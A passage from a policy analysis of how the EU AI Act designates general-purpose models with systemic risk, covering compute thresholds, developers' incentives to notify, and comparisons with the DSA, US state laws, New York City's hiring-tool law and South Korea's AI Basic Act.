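The definition of systemic risk suggests that reach alone is not enough for designation. Under Article 52(4), the Commission designates a model "as presenting systemic risks", and Article 3(65) limits those to risks specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. The definition mentions reach only as one way such a risk can affect the market. Hacker and colleagues conclude that the criteria in Annex XIII, though they look broader, remain tied to the most advanced models. Röttger and colleagues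 unintentionally support this narrower reading by stressing that any reasonably capable language model can have harmful biases, which would mean that the risk is not specific to advanced capabilities.

The Commission uses this reasoning in its Guidelines when it lets providers rebut the presumption based on capabilities alone. The chatbot's provider would cite that passage to the Commission.

The Commission's best answer is that this reading makes the words "or an impact" redundant. But they can have a narrower meaning. A model might score lower than the leading models on general tests and still have an equivalent impact because it works unusually well with tools or excels in one dangerous field. Wide use could also be the deciding factor for a model slightly behind the leading ones. Either interpretation gives the words a purpose without covering every popular model.

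A designation based on reach alone would probably fail in court. Courts may defer to the Commission on technical judgments, but the meaning of "systemic risk" is a question of law.

Such a designation would also achieve little. Röttger and colleagues compared the harms that come from a model's wide reach with a draft of the code of practice, and found that duties such as adversarial testing and protecting model weights mainly address risks from dangerous capabilities. A provider could add tests for bias to its risk reports, but there is little point in guarding the weights of a two-year-old model when better ones are free to download. The Digital Services Act is better suited to a mediocre but popular chatbot, because its strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, whatever their technical quality.

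### A protein model: ESM3

ESM3 is a family of three models for designing proteins, with 1.4, 7 and 98 billion parameters. Given part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, the models predict the rest. Anyone can download the smallest, but the company EvolutionaryScale offers the larger two only through its own interface, with safety filters.

In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) argue that the Commission should designate ESM3. They divide a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judge that ESM3 could make four of these steps easier, including design and weaponisation. They acknowledge that these judgments are subjective and based on the model's documentation. They also cite researchers who think that today's biological tools are unlikely to add much risk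 in practice.

The legal argument for designating ESM3 starts from the definition of a general-purpose AI model, which requires "significant generality" without explaining the term. Under one recital, models with at least a billion parameters count as general if they were trained on a large amount of data with self-supervision, and even the smallest ESM3 model has 1.4 billion. Annex XIII mentions biological sequences, and another recital lists weapons development as a systemic risk. The Commission could therefore accept that a model is general if it performs many different tasks within biology, and then designate ESM3 under Article 51(1)(b).

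The Commission's Guidelines are an obstacle to designating ESM3 because it fails their test for a general-purpose model. It does not generate human language, or images or video from text. The Commission requires language because "no other modality confers such a wide range of capabilities". Qureshi and colleagues accept that ESM3 fails the test, but the Guidelines are not binding and allow case-by-case assessment.

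The strongest objection is that Annex XIII applies only to models that are already general-purpose, so it can't make a specialised model count as one. ESM3 can design a protein and predict its shape, but it can't explain the result to a student, translate a letter or write a computer program. If performing many tasks within one science made a model general-purpose, a model that forecasts rain, wind and temperature might qualify too, but the Guidelines expressly exclude weather models. Annex XIII's reference to biological sequences also makes sense even if ESM3 isn't covered, because a language model that can read and write genetic code is more worrying than one that can't.

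*A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi et al., 2025), in the JRC collection, offers a way to test generality. A conference paper, *A Framework for the Categorisation of General-Purpose AI Models*, summarises the method. It measures a model in four areas and combines the results into one generality score: attention, comprehension and expression, learning and abstraction, and quantitative and logical reasoning. A model that takes no human language as input would presumably score poorly in most of these areas.

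There also seems to be a mistake in the paper's figures. Qureshi and colleagues give the smallest model's training compute as 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP, on 771 billion tokens. The short formula from the Guidelines gives a very different result:

6 × (1.4 × 10^9) × (7.71 × 10^11) ≈ 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP

The larger figure probably belongs to the model with 98 billion parameters, which would reach it after a little more than two passes through the same data. If so, the publicly downloadable version is far below even 10^23 FLOP and fails the compute part of the Guidelines' test as well as the language part.

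Qureshi and colleagues prefer designating ESM3 now and revising the Guidelines soon after. They also suggest amending Article 51 so that a model can be classified as posing systemic risk without being general-purpose, or using other laws, such as the rules on exports of dual-use goods or the proposed Biotech Act. Amending Article 51 would take much longer but is the better solution, because a court might overturn a designation that stretches "general-purpose" this far. Designation also could not recall already-downloaded copies of the smallest model.

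### A capable model trained cheaply

The Chinese company DeepSeek showed in December 2024 how capable a model could be with far less than 10^25 FLOP. Its DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, and the company trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The short formula gives:

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

DeepSeek-V3 was trained with a third of the threshold compute, yet DeepSeek reported results comparable with those of leading closed models such as GPT-4o. The Commission could not have designated the model on its release, because Chapter V did not apply until August 2025. If it had applied, the benchmarks would have been the main argument for designation, and the low compute a weak argument against it. The number of business users would have been hard to establish, since anyone could host the model. Newer models have since overtaken DeepSeek-V3, so the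 benchmark argument would fail today.

In 2026, the problem arises with models like the distilled one from the earlier example, which matched the leading models in independent tests with only 6 × 10^24 FLOP. The Commission should begin with those tests, because its case for designation depends on them. The provider's best reply would be that the tests overstate the model's capabilities, for instance because its training data contained the test questions or because it learned to imitate a stronger model only on familiar problems.

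The Commission could check this with unpublished questions, as Hobbhahn and colleagues also recommend. If the model were 2 points behind the leaders on public tests and 3 points behind on unpublished ones, the case for designation would be strong. If it were 20 points behind on the unpublished tests, the Commission could hardly call its capabilities equivalent. It could then ask how the developer had trained the model, to help explain the result.

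The treatment of a model that matches the leading models of six months ago is much less clear. This may be the more common case, because a company that learns from other developers' models is usually somewhat behind them. If "equivalent" means equal, such a model is never in the class, however dangerous those earlier models were. If the word allows for a gap, the Act doesn't specify how large it can be. The Commission could reasonably accept a small gap, particularly if the model also had many users or performed well in a dangerous field.

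### Changing the criteria by delegated act

The Commission can change both the threshold and the criteria without new legislation. Article 51(3), in the European Commission's edition, requires it to keep the thresholds up to date, and Article 52(4) allows it to amend Annex XIII by "specifying and updating" the criteria. Article 51(3) is slightly carelessly drafted, since it refers to thresholds in paragraphs 1 and 2, but paragraph 1 contains no number.

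The Commission does not appear to have used either power. The threshold is still 10^25 FLOP, and the business-user figure is still 10,000.

The Commission could use a delegated act to fix several weaknesses in Annex XIII. It could count active users instead of registered ones, limit the count to the EU and to a particular month, and name the relevant benchmarks. "Specifying" the criteria might also include giving them weights. It is less certain that "updating" them would let the Commission add a new one, such as use in hospitals or power grids. A delegated act on Annex XIII could not change the definition of systemic risk in Article 3, so it could not settle whether reach alone is enough.

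New benchmarks under Article 51(3) would make a bigger difference, because they would end the Guidelines' narrow reading of the duty to notify. The developer of a highly capable model trained below the compute threshold might then have to test it and notify the Commission, and the Commission would need the Annex XIII criteria less often.

However, delegated acts may be too slow for the six-monthly updates that Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend. If the Commission adopted an update in January, it would have to wait until April to enter into force, or until July, when the next update would be due, if Parliament or the Council extended the period for objections. It could enter into force earlier only if both told the Commission that they would not object.

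## What incentives shape how developers classify their own models?

A developer knows how much compute it used and how well its model performs long before the Commission does. Whether it shares this information depends partly on how burdensome notification is and what happens to companies that fail to notify. Nobody seems to have measured how these incentives affect AI developers, and the Commission does not appear to have fined anyone for failing to notify. But the rules are specific enough to calculate when a developer would benefit from not notifying, and there is evidence from other laws under which companies classify themselves.

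### When does silence pay?

Suppose that a provider knows its model is above 10^25 FLOP and cares only about money. If it notifies, it pays C, the extra cost of meeting the systemic-risk duties. If it stays silent, it pays nothing unless the Commission finds out, and then it pays a fine, F. If p is the probability that the Commission finds out, silence pays as long as:

C > p × F

Silence stops paying once p reaches C divided by F.

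A provider with a turnover of €2 billion faces a maximum fine of €60 million, which is 3 percent of turnover, because this is higher than the fixed alternative of €15 million. If compliance costs €5 million over the model's commercial life, failing to notify no longer saves money on average once the probability of detection reaches 8.3 percent (5 ÷ 60). The €5 million is an illustrative assumption, not an estimate of actual costs.

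The Commission rarely has to impose the maximum fine, though. If the provider expects a fine of €6 million, the break-even chance of being caught rises to 5 ÷ 6, or 83 percent. A cynical provider would keep quiet if it thought the chance was lower.

That figure overstates the benefit of staying silent, because a provider that is caught still has to comply. In the worst case, it pays the full €5 million compliance cost on top of the fine, and the break-even point falls to 5 ÷ 11, or 45 percent. It may also lose customers or have to take the model off the market temporarily. If that costs another €20 million, the break-even point falls to 5 ÷ 31, or 16 percent.

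| What the provider expects if it is caught | Silence stops paying at |
|---|---|
| The maximum fine of €60 million | 8.3% |
| A fine of €6 million | 83% |
| A fine of €6 million, and €5 million for compliance after all | 45% |
| The same, and €20 million in lost business | 16% |

The incentive to notify depends heavily on the size of the company. A company with a turnover of €100 billion faces a maximum fine of €3 billion. Even if compliance cost €50 million, a 1.7 percent chance of detection would make silence more expensive on average, assuming the full fine. A start-up with a turnover of €100 million faces the fixed maximum of €15 million. If silence saved it €5 million, a twentieth of its turnover, the break-even chance of detection would be 33 percent. Open-source developers have more to lose from classification than others of the same size, because it also ends their exemptions.

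C includes only the spending that notification would add, so a company that already tests its models for dangerous capabilities and guards its weights saves little by not notifying. If notification would add only €500,000 to its costs, the break-even point is 8.3 percent even with a fine of €6 million.

The probability of detection also grows with time. A 3 percent chance each year comes to about 14 percent over five years. The provider can't count on the European Commission running out of time either, because the five-year time limit for fines starts only when the breach ends and is paused while the Commission's decision is before the EU courts.

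Most companies don't use a formula like this to decide whether to obey the law. A company that did would take a risk by writing it down, since an email weighing the fine against the savings would be good evidence that the breach was intentional.

### Why staying just below the threshold is cheaper than hiding

The incentives are different for a company that can keep its model below 10^25 FLOP. Suppose company A trains a model with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP and tells no one, while company B stops training at 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Both release their models on 1 January 2027, and the Commission designates both on 1 January 2029.

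Company A has been in breach of both the duty to notify and the extra duties for at least two years. Company B normally has no such duties for those two years, because under the European Commission's Guidelines they begin when the Commission informs it of the designation. Unlike company A, it can also ask for reassessment after six months.

So B pays for compliance two years late, or never, and faces no fine for the time before the designation. Its only disadvantage is a slightly weaker model. B used 14 percent less compute than A, but developers usually have to multiply their compute to get a clear improvement, so many customers would not notice the difference.

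Compliance can also be expensive relative to a training run of this size. With the chips from the Commission's example, 1.1 × 10^25 operations take about 6.2 million chip-hours. At an assumed rent of €2 an hour, that is about €12 million, so €5 million for compliance would add 40 percent to the cost. A run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP would cost roughly €340 million on the same assumptions, and compliance would add 1.5 percent.

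The leading developers have little reason to keep their best models below the 10^25 FLOP threshold. A company that planned to train a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP would have to cut that compute by 97 percent, and it would no longer be a leading developer. The incentive to stay below the threshold is strongest for companies some way behind, whose models would end up near it anyway.

Company B's position has one weakness. If its model turned out to match the leading ones, the Commission could argue that B had the extra duties from the beginning. The footnote in the Guidelines that ties notification to compute would not help B, because it does not cover the duties in Article 55.

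This gives B a reason not to test its model thoroughly. A company that has never run the relevant benchmarks can claim that it did not know how capable its model was. The Commission could argue that failing to test was negligent, but its case would be weaker than one against a company that had the results on file.

### Legal ways to stay below or outside

The simplest way to stay under the compute limit is to train a smaller model or use less training data. Later updates add to a model's total compute, but a company close to the limit could start a new pre-training run, which resets the count as long as it does not reuse the old weights.

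Distillation saves much more, because the compute that went into the parent model does not count. Suppose that a parent model was trained with 10^26 FLOP and uses 500 billion parameters for each token. It writes 2 trillion tokens of training material for a smaller model with 50 billion parameters, which then trains on 10 trillion tokens in total. Writing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on one takes about six:

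Writing the material: 2 × (5 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^12) = 2 × 10^24 FLOP

Training the smaller model: 6 × (5 × 10^10) × (1 × 10^13) = 3 × 10^24 FLOP

The official total is 5 × 10^24, half the threshold, although the smaller model learned from one trained with ten times the threshold. If the company made the synthetic material public, the first line would also be excluded, reducing the total to 3 × 10^24. Competitors could then use the material too, which is probably why few companies would do this just to lower their count.

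This method has limits. Under the single-model rule, a company that shrinks its own large model and continues from the same weights has probably not created a new model, though a smaller model trained from scratch should count separately. A company that distils someone else's model may be breaking that developer's terms of use, whatever its position under the AI Act.

Developers can also move computation from training to use by letting the model work through a problem at length before it answers. This doesn't count as training computation when the model is answering a customer's question. It is an expensive substitute because the developer pays for it with every question but pays for training only once. If the developer later trains the model on the answers without publishing them, the computation that produced them does count.

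Favourable accounting is the method closest to cheating. Suppose one reasonable way of estimating compute gives 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP and another gives 1.06 × 10^25. The provider may use the lower figure if it honestly considers it the better estimate. The 30 percent margin in the Guidelines applies to the provider's "best judgement", so it doesn't protect a provider that believes the higher figure but reports the lower one. To check, an investigator could compare the provider's documented assumptions with its internal records.

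Finally, a company can keep a model out of the EU. It could sell its strongest model elsewhere and offer European customers a smaller one. This avoids the rules most completely, but it is normally the most expensive option because the company gives up the model's European revenue to save on compliance.

### What developers are known to have done

Developers openly use most of these methods, but generally for other reasons. Distillation makes a model cheaper to run, and longer reasoning gives better answers. DeepSeek trained its V3 model with about a third of the threshold compute at a time when American export controls limited Chinese companies' access to advanced chips, which is enough to explain the low figure.

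In the one well-known case of a developer withholding models from the EU, Meta announced in July 2024 that it would not release its next multimodal models there, and blamed the unpredictable regulatory environment. Its complaint was mainly about data protection law and the use of Europeans' posts for training. The case shows that a large developer will hold a model back from Europe, but not that it would do so over systemic-risk rules.

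No developer appears to have said that it limited a training run because of the 10^25 threshold, and no public investigation has found one that did. The idea that companies are doing so is conjecture, though it is plausible for those near the threshold. It would be hard to prove even with inside information, because a developer might also choose a smaller model for being cheaper and faster.

### Reasons to notify

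For a developer above the threshold, the best reason to notify is that a training run is hard to keep secret. If 200 people at a company know roughly how much compute a run used, and each has a one in a thousand chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is about 18 percent. That is more than twice the break-even point under the maximum fine. The real figure could be much higher or lower. Staff do not make these decisions independently, and a single scandal might prompt several to come forward.

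The AI Office's whistleblower tool has also made reporting easier. According to The Brussels Times, the office has appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as Lead Scientific Adviser, which should help it judge whether a tip about compute is credible.

A company's own publicity can also be evidence that it should have considered notifying a model. Developers like to tell investors how many chips they have and how their models compare with the best in the field. A provider that advertises a model as equal to the leading ones will struggle to explain to the Commission why it never considered notifying.

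Customers also influence how providers classify their models. A careful buyer that plans to modify a model will ask about its systemic-risk status and may want the answer in the contract. A provider that gives a false answer risks a claim from the buyer as well as a fine. Buyers also have reason to avoid a model that the Commission might order off the market.

Notifying gives a provider some legal certainty and the opportunity to submit a rebuttal. It also opens a working relationship with the AI Office, which encourages informal cooperation during training so that companies can release their models on time. The Guidelines promise "particular consideration" to providers that had not released a systemic-risk model before August 2025 and have trouble complying, but a provider can hardly ask for this without notifying.

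The code of practice also affects a provider's incentive to notify. The European Commission may reduce fines for providers that have implemented commitments under the code, and it will focus on checking whether signatories follow it. Providers that do not sign may receive more requests for information and model access. Signatories are not required to notify as a result of signing, but those that sign up to the safety commitments have already accepted much of the compliance burden they could avoid by not notifying.

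Reputation probably matters most to the largest developers. They have made public promises about safety, and being caught hiding a model would embarrass them in every market, not only in Europe. A smaller company might find classification flattering, since it would put its model on an official list of the most advanced. This is speculation, though, and companies have shown no enthusiasm for being listed under other EU laws.

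### Employers in New York City

Under New York City's Local Law 144, employers decide for themselves whether the law applies to them. Since July 2023, those that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion have had to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish the results and inform applicants. A tool is covered only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule other conclusions, so two employers using the same software can reach different conclusions about whether it is covered.

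*Null Compliance* (2024) is a study of how employers responded. In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers as job seekers would, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers checked the students' findings and wrote to the employers to ask whether the search had missed anything. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 (about 5 percent) had published an audit.

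According to the study, the 95 percent of employers with no audit on their websites may not all have broken the law. An employer might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool was not covered, might still be looking for an auditor, or might have hidden the report where a student couldn't find it. The researchers use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider can count the companies that comply but not the ones that don't. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. Some were surely right, but nobody can tell how many.

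One company that replied used automated tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City because of the law. An AI developer might similarly keep a model out of the EU to avoid being subject to its rules.

The study also found that companies have a legal reason to keep quiet, apart from the price of an audit. A published audit could help people sue them for discrimination, and a lawsuit can cost far more than the city's penalties, which come to at most $547,500 a year for a violation that continues every day. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that some clients had paid for an audit and then not published it. AI developers face less of this risk because they notify the Commission in confidence. But a developer below the threshold can have a similar reason to avoid learning how capable its model is.

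The number of published audits grew slowly. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) searched for every public audit report under the law and had found 44 by early November 2024.

A later audit by the New York State Comptroller examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the auditors called the enforcement "ineffective". The city had reviewed the published bias audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same material. They also called the city's hotline with test complaints, and 75 percent of the calls never reached the responsible department.

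These numbers are weaker evidence about self-classification than they seem. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, explains that the 32 companies were already known to have published audits. They had accepted that the law applied to them, so the review covered the quality of their compliance and not the companies that had published nothing. The 17 problems are also only potential violations, and one company may account for several. The city replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but it refused to search actively for companies that had wrongly left themselves out, so it is not surprising that it had little evidence of them.

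New York's experience is most relevant to AI models below the compute threshold, where a developer must itself judge whether its model matches the most advanced ones. It is less relevant above the threshold, because a figure in FLOP leaves much less room for interpretation than the weight a recruiter gives to a score. The AI Office also has far fewer companies to watch and can demand their records. The study covered only employers likely to hire Cornell graduates, most of them outside the technology industry, so its 5 percent figure is not a sound basis for predicting how many AI developers will notify.

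### Platforms that count their own users

Online platforms are a closer match because their status depends on a number. Under the Digital Services Act, they publish their user figures at least every six months, and those with 45 million or more monthly users in the EU face stricter rules. Like a model provider, a platform does its own measuring and benefits from a low result.

The best-documented dispute concerns Stripchat, an adult entertainment site. According to ABC Color's *Justicia UE avala que Bruselas designara a Stripchat como plataforma* (2026), Stripchat's owner, Technius, reported 31.8 million monthly users in February 2023. The Commission put the number at more than 62 million and designated the site that December. Both had used data from the analytics company Similarweb.

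The difference came from a single adjustment. The Legal 500's *European General Court Addresses User Calculations Under The Digital Services Act* (2026) explains that Technius had deducted 49 percent for "bounces", visitors who look at one page and leave. That reduces 62 million to 31.6 million, almost exactly the reported figure. The Commission replied that Similarweb's count of unique visitors already left out many of those people, so Technius was removing them twice. The EU's General Court agreed in October 2026. Adnkronos' *Stripchat è piattaforma molto grande* reports the court's finding that the company's method had "artificially" reduced the number of users.

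Technius used a bad method to count its users, which makes it look as if it shrank its own numbers, but it may still have been right that it was below the threshold. Similarweb later revised its own method and estimated 37.3 million users for the same period, which is below the threshold. The judges still ruled against Technius because they assessed the decision on the information available at the time. CNA's *Stripchat loses legal fight against EU tech label* notes that the company can still appeal on points of law.

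Other platforms have had similar arguments with the Commission. Pornhub reported 38 million users, according to ALTIUS's *Size matters*, and Biometric Update's *Adult content sites maneuver to escape VLOP designation under EU’s DSA* describes its owner's claim that the Commission was wrong to designate it. The online retailer Zalando objected that the Commission had misread its user figures, since it sells its own goods alongside those of other companies. cash.ch's *Zalando muss strengere Regeln für Online-Dienste beachten* reports that Zalando could not tell which of its more than 83 million users had seen the other companies' offers, so the court let the Commission count them all. RTÉ also reports that the judges accepted the 83 million figure. An AI provider that can't separate training from research in its compute records could likewise have all of that compute counted.

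Many platforms have reported user numbers high enough for them to be designated. Brussels Signal (2025) reports that WhatsApp declared about 46.8 million users of its channels for the second half of 2024, only 4 percent above the threshold. The journalist Foo gives 50.5 million for Google's navigation app Waze. The adult site XNXX also supplied a figure above the threshold before its designation, according to heise online's *Digital Services Act*.

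WhatsApp and Waze belong to Meta and Google, which already had to follow the stricter rules for other services. They had lawyers and procedures in place, so one more designation added relatively little work, while reporting a false figure would have risked a fine of up to 6 percent of worldwide turnover. This fits the calculation above, but two companies are not enough to prove it, and XNXX fits less well.

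According to heise online, XNXX, XVideos, Pornhub and Stripchat all declared far fewer users after designation than six months earlier, and only XNXX remained above the threshold of 45 million. The sites had a motive to report lower figures, because the European Commission revokes a designation after a full year below the threshold. But they may also have lost users or corrected earlier mistakes, and the published totals aren't enough to tell which.

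These cases suggest that companies near a threshold tend to argue about what counts rather than hide. AI providers could argue in the same way about synthetic data, reward models and failed experiments. The cases can't show how often companies underreport, because a false figure that nobody questions never appears in the news. The Commission's task may also be harder for AI models than these cases suggest. It could check Stripchat's figure against data from an analytics company, but no equivalent service measures how long a developer's chips were running.

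### Mergers just below the reporting limit

The best evidence of companies staying just under a threshold comes from research on mergers. In the United States, companies must notify the competition authorities of a planned merger if its value is above a certain amount. *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition* (Kepler, Naiker and Stewart, 2023) found about 40 percent more deals than expected just below that amount. Their contract terms also tended to give the companies more room to agree on a low official price.

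*Stealth Consolidation* (Wollmann, 2019) examines what happened after the United States sharply raised the deal size above which companies must report a merger in 2001. Investigations of the newly exempt deals fell to almost nothing, and more of those deals were between competitors. The authorities could still investigate smaller deals, but they seldom found unreported ones. The AI Office may face the same difficulty with models below 10^25 FLOP, which the Commission can designate but whose developers usually have no duty to notify it.

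Both findings support the idea that companies will adjust a number they control when this is easy and legal, but they are not a reliable guide to how many AI developers will do so. Two companies can lower a deal's stated price and make up the difference elsewhere in the contract, whereas a developer that cuts its compute gets a different model unless it uses distillation or another substitute.

The research would also be hard to repeat for AI because there are only a small number of large models to compare, rather than thousands of mergers. Most developers do not publish their training compute, and outside estimates are usually too rough to show whether a model is just below or just above the threshold. Only the Commission could do the test properly, by asking providers for the compute figures of their models on both sides of the threshold.

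## How do other laws decide who is covered?

California, New York and Illinois define the AI companies they regulate by compute and revenue, and leave each company to work out whether it is covered. In South Korea, a business can also ask the government for a ruling. The closest match to the AI Act's procedure is in two EU laws on online services, under which companies report their own numbers and the European Commission then decides whether they are covered.

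### The American tests: compute and revenue

California was first, enacting SB 53 in September 2025. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), AGORA's copy of the law, defines a frontier model as a foundation model (roughly the AI Act's general-purpose model) trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's figure. Anyone who has trained such a model, or started to, is a "frontier developer". A frontier developer is also a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

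All frontier developers must publish a short report with each new model, report critical safety incidents, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk and respect the law's protections for whistleblowers. Large frontier developers must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and regularly send the state a summary of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally.

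New York and Illinois adopted the same two numbers. New York's governor signed a first version of the RAISE Act in December 2025 and the final version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. Both laws take effect on 1 January 2027, although some of the Illinois duties start a year later.

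The AI Act has no equivalent of the revenue test. Under that test, a research company that has raised billions from investors but sells nothing would not be a large frontier developer, however powerful its models. New York and Illinois also seem unable to fine such a company for violating its reporting duties, because the penalty clauses in both laws cover only violations by *large* frontier developers.

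All three laws count the compute used for the original training run and for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, which makes them clearer about reinforcement learning than the Commission's Guidelines. They do not mention synthetic data, so a developer could argue that the compute used to generate it does not count.

California and New York count a company as a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 computing operations. A company that lightly fine-tunes someone else's frontier model is therefore not covered, so these states don't need an equivalent of the EU's one-third rule.

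The state laws handle unreleased models better than the AI Act does. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model, whether or not it plans to sell it. New York limits its law to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state, but in-house use can meet that condition. The dispute over whether the AI Act covered OpenAI's internal research model would hardly arise under the state laws if the model was trained with more than 10^26 operations.

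### Registration and audits

California has no register of frontier developers. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* bars large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they file a disclosure statement and pay their share of the cost of supervision. They must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially. The state publishes a list of the companies that have filed.

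The statement covers the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts. The law doesn't specifically require a compute figure or a list of models, but DIGIT, the supervising office within the state's Department of Financial Services, can demand more information. DIGIT has already opened its registration portal, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, and companies must register by 1 January 2027.

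A company that fails to file can face a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, plus its unpaid share of the costs. A full year's penalty is less than 0.1% of the revenue that makes a company "large". The penalty alone would not deter a company that wanted to stay off the list, but OpenAI and Anthropic could hardly claim to be too small. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* names both among the companies that must register.

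Illinois has a similar register, with yearly renewal and the same daily penalty. It is also the first state to require independent audits. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large frontier developer to hire an auditor every year, starting in 2028 or 90 days after the developer first qualifies, whichever is later. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other. The auditor can see unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted version of the audit report within 30 days of receiving the report. New York's legislators dropped a similar audit requirement from their final text, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

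This kind of audit does little to identify companies that have wrongly left themselves out. The auditor checks whether a large frontier developer has complied, and a company that doesn't consider itself one will not hire an auditor. New York City's law on hiring tools had the same problem.

### Can a state regulator add a company that fails the tests?

No official in any of the three states can apply the law to a developer that does not meet the numerical tests. The closest equivalent to such a power is the hearing that New York and Illinois must hold before they penalise a company for not filing a statement. The regulator could settle a dispute about compute or revenue at the hearing, but would have to apply the tests as written.

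Even that power is unclearly drafted, because the penalty clauses in both states refer to anyone who develops, deploys or operates a "large frontier model", a term that neither law defines. The term presumably means a frontier model of a large frontier developer, but the first company accused under the clause will probably dispute that.

New York's office can also adopt rules to implement the law and consider additional reporting requirements. It probably cannot change the 10^26 figure or the revenue test, because those are in the law itself.

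California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53's findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". If a developer used 6 × 10^24 FLOP to distill a model that matched the leading ones, the Commission could designate it, but California would need a new law to cover it.

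State agencies can only recommend changes to the definitions. California's Department of Technology must do so every year, starting by 1 January 2027. It must consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will cover it, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. The criteria are sensible, but they favour compute and revenue over benchmarks, because developers can only forecast benchmark scores before training. New York's office will report on possible updates from 2028 and the Illinois agency from 2029.

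California had considered giving a state body more power. The California State Assembly's *SB 1047* describes committee amendments to an earlier bill, proposed in 2024, that would have let the body update the definition of a covered model from 2027. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) recounts. In his veto message, he objected that focusing on the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. The law he signed a year later also focuses on the largest models.

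### South Korea: asking the ministry

South Korea's AI Basic Act has applied since 22 January 2026. It has a category for "high-impact" AI, which covers systems that could significantly affect people's lives, safety or fundamental rights in listed fields such as healthcare, energy, hiring and lending. A business must check for itself whether its system is high-impact. If it is unsure, Article 33 lets it ask the Ministry of Science and ICT for confirmation. The ministry can consult experts, and the implementing decree gives it 30 days to answer, extendable once by another 30 days.

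This category, like the AI Act's "high-risk" systems, depends on how a system is used. Korea deals with very large models separately in Article 32, which requires operators to manage safety risks throughout a system's life if its training compute reaches a threshold set by decree. The decree sets the threshold at 10^26 FLOP, the same as in the American states, and adds conditions about how advanced and risky the system is. The confirmation procedure in Article 33 does not cover this test, so a developer close to 10^26 FLOP has to do its own calculation.

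There has been little enforcement so far. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, which ends in late January 2027. It is too early to know how often businesses will ask for confirmation or how strict the ministry's answers will be.

A Korean-style procedure would still be useful in the EU because it would give honest developers more certainty. A developer whose model is below 10^25 FLOP, but possibly as capable as the leading ones, has no formal way to ask the Commission whether the model is in the class. It can talk to the AI Office informally, or notify and attach a rebuttal, but neither gives it a right to an answer within a month. The procedure would do much less about less honest developers. A company told that its model is in the class can no longer plead ignorance, so the companies with the weakest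 arguments for being outside it have the most reason not to ask.

### The Digital Services Act and ChatGPT

The Digital Services Act has one of the simplest tests of these laws. A service faces stricter duties if it has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The Commission normally relies on the figures that companies publish, but it can use other data, as it did with Stripchat. A service above the threshold cannot avoid designation by arguing that it is harmless. The stricter duties begin four months after the Commission notifies the company of its designation.

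On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, and Reddit and Roblox as very large online platforms. All three had themselves declared enough users to qualify. OpenAI reported 159 million monthly users for the six months to March 2026, about three and a half times the threshold for designation (Stanciuc, 2026, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*). Roblox only just exceeded the threshold, with roughly 46.6 million users, according to Mondaq.

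OpenAI had already reported about 120 million users of ChatGPT's search function for the six months to September 2025, so the user count was not in serious doubt. The harder question was whether a chatbot that answers in its own words is a search engine. According to Mondaq, the Commission treated ChatGPT as a "hybrid service", which works as a search engine because it can search the web in response to a user's prompt.

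That reasoning also shows why the designation applies to a service and not a model. OpenAI could replace every model behind ChatGPT, and the designation would remain as long as enough people used the search function. If OpenAI removed web search, the reason for the designation would disappear, even though the models would be just as capable. The designation also does not cover the products of other businesses that buy access to OpenAI's models.

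The duties differ for the same reason. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with rules on risks such as illegal content, harm to minors and interference with elections, and it will need independent audits. These rules have little to do with how well OpenAI protects model weights or tests whether its models could help someone make biological weapons.

The one real connection between the two laws is recital 118 of the AI Act. If a model is built into a designated platform or search engine, the provider is presumed to meet the corresponding duties under the AI Act, unless significant systemic risks emerge that the Digital Services Act does not cover. OpenAI might therefore avoid assessing the same election risks twice. The presumption affects how a provider meets its duties under the AI Act, but the provider still has those duties.

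### The Digital Markets Act: rebuttals and a qualitative designation

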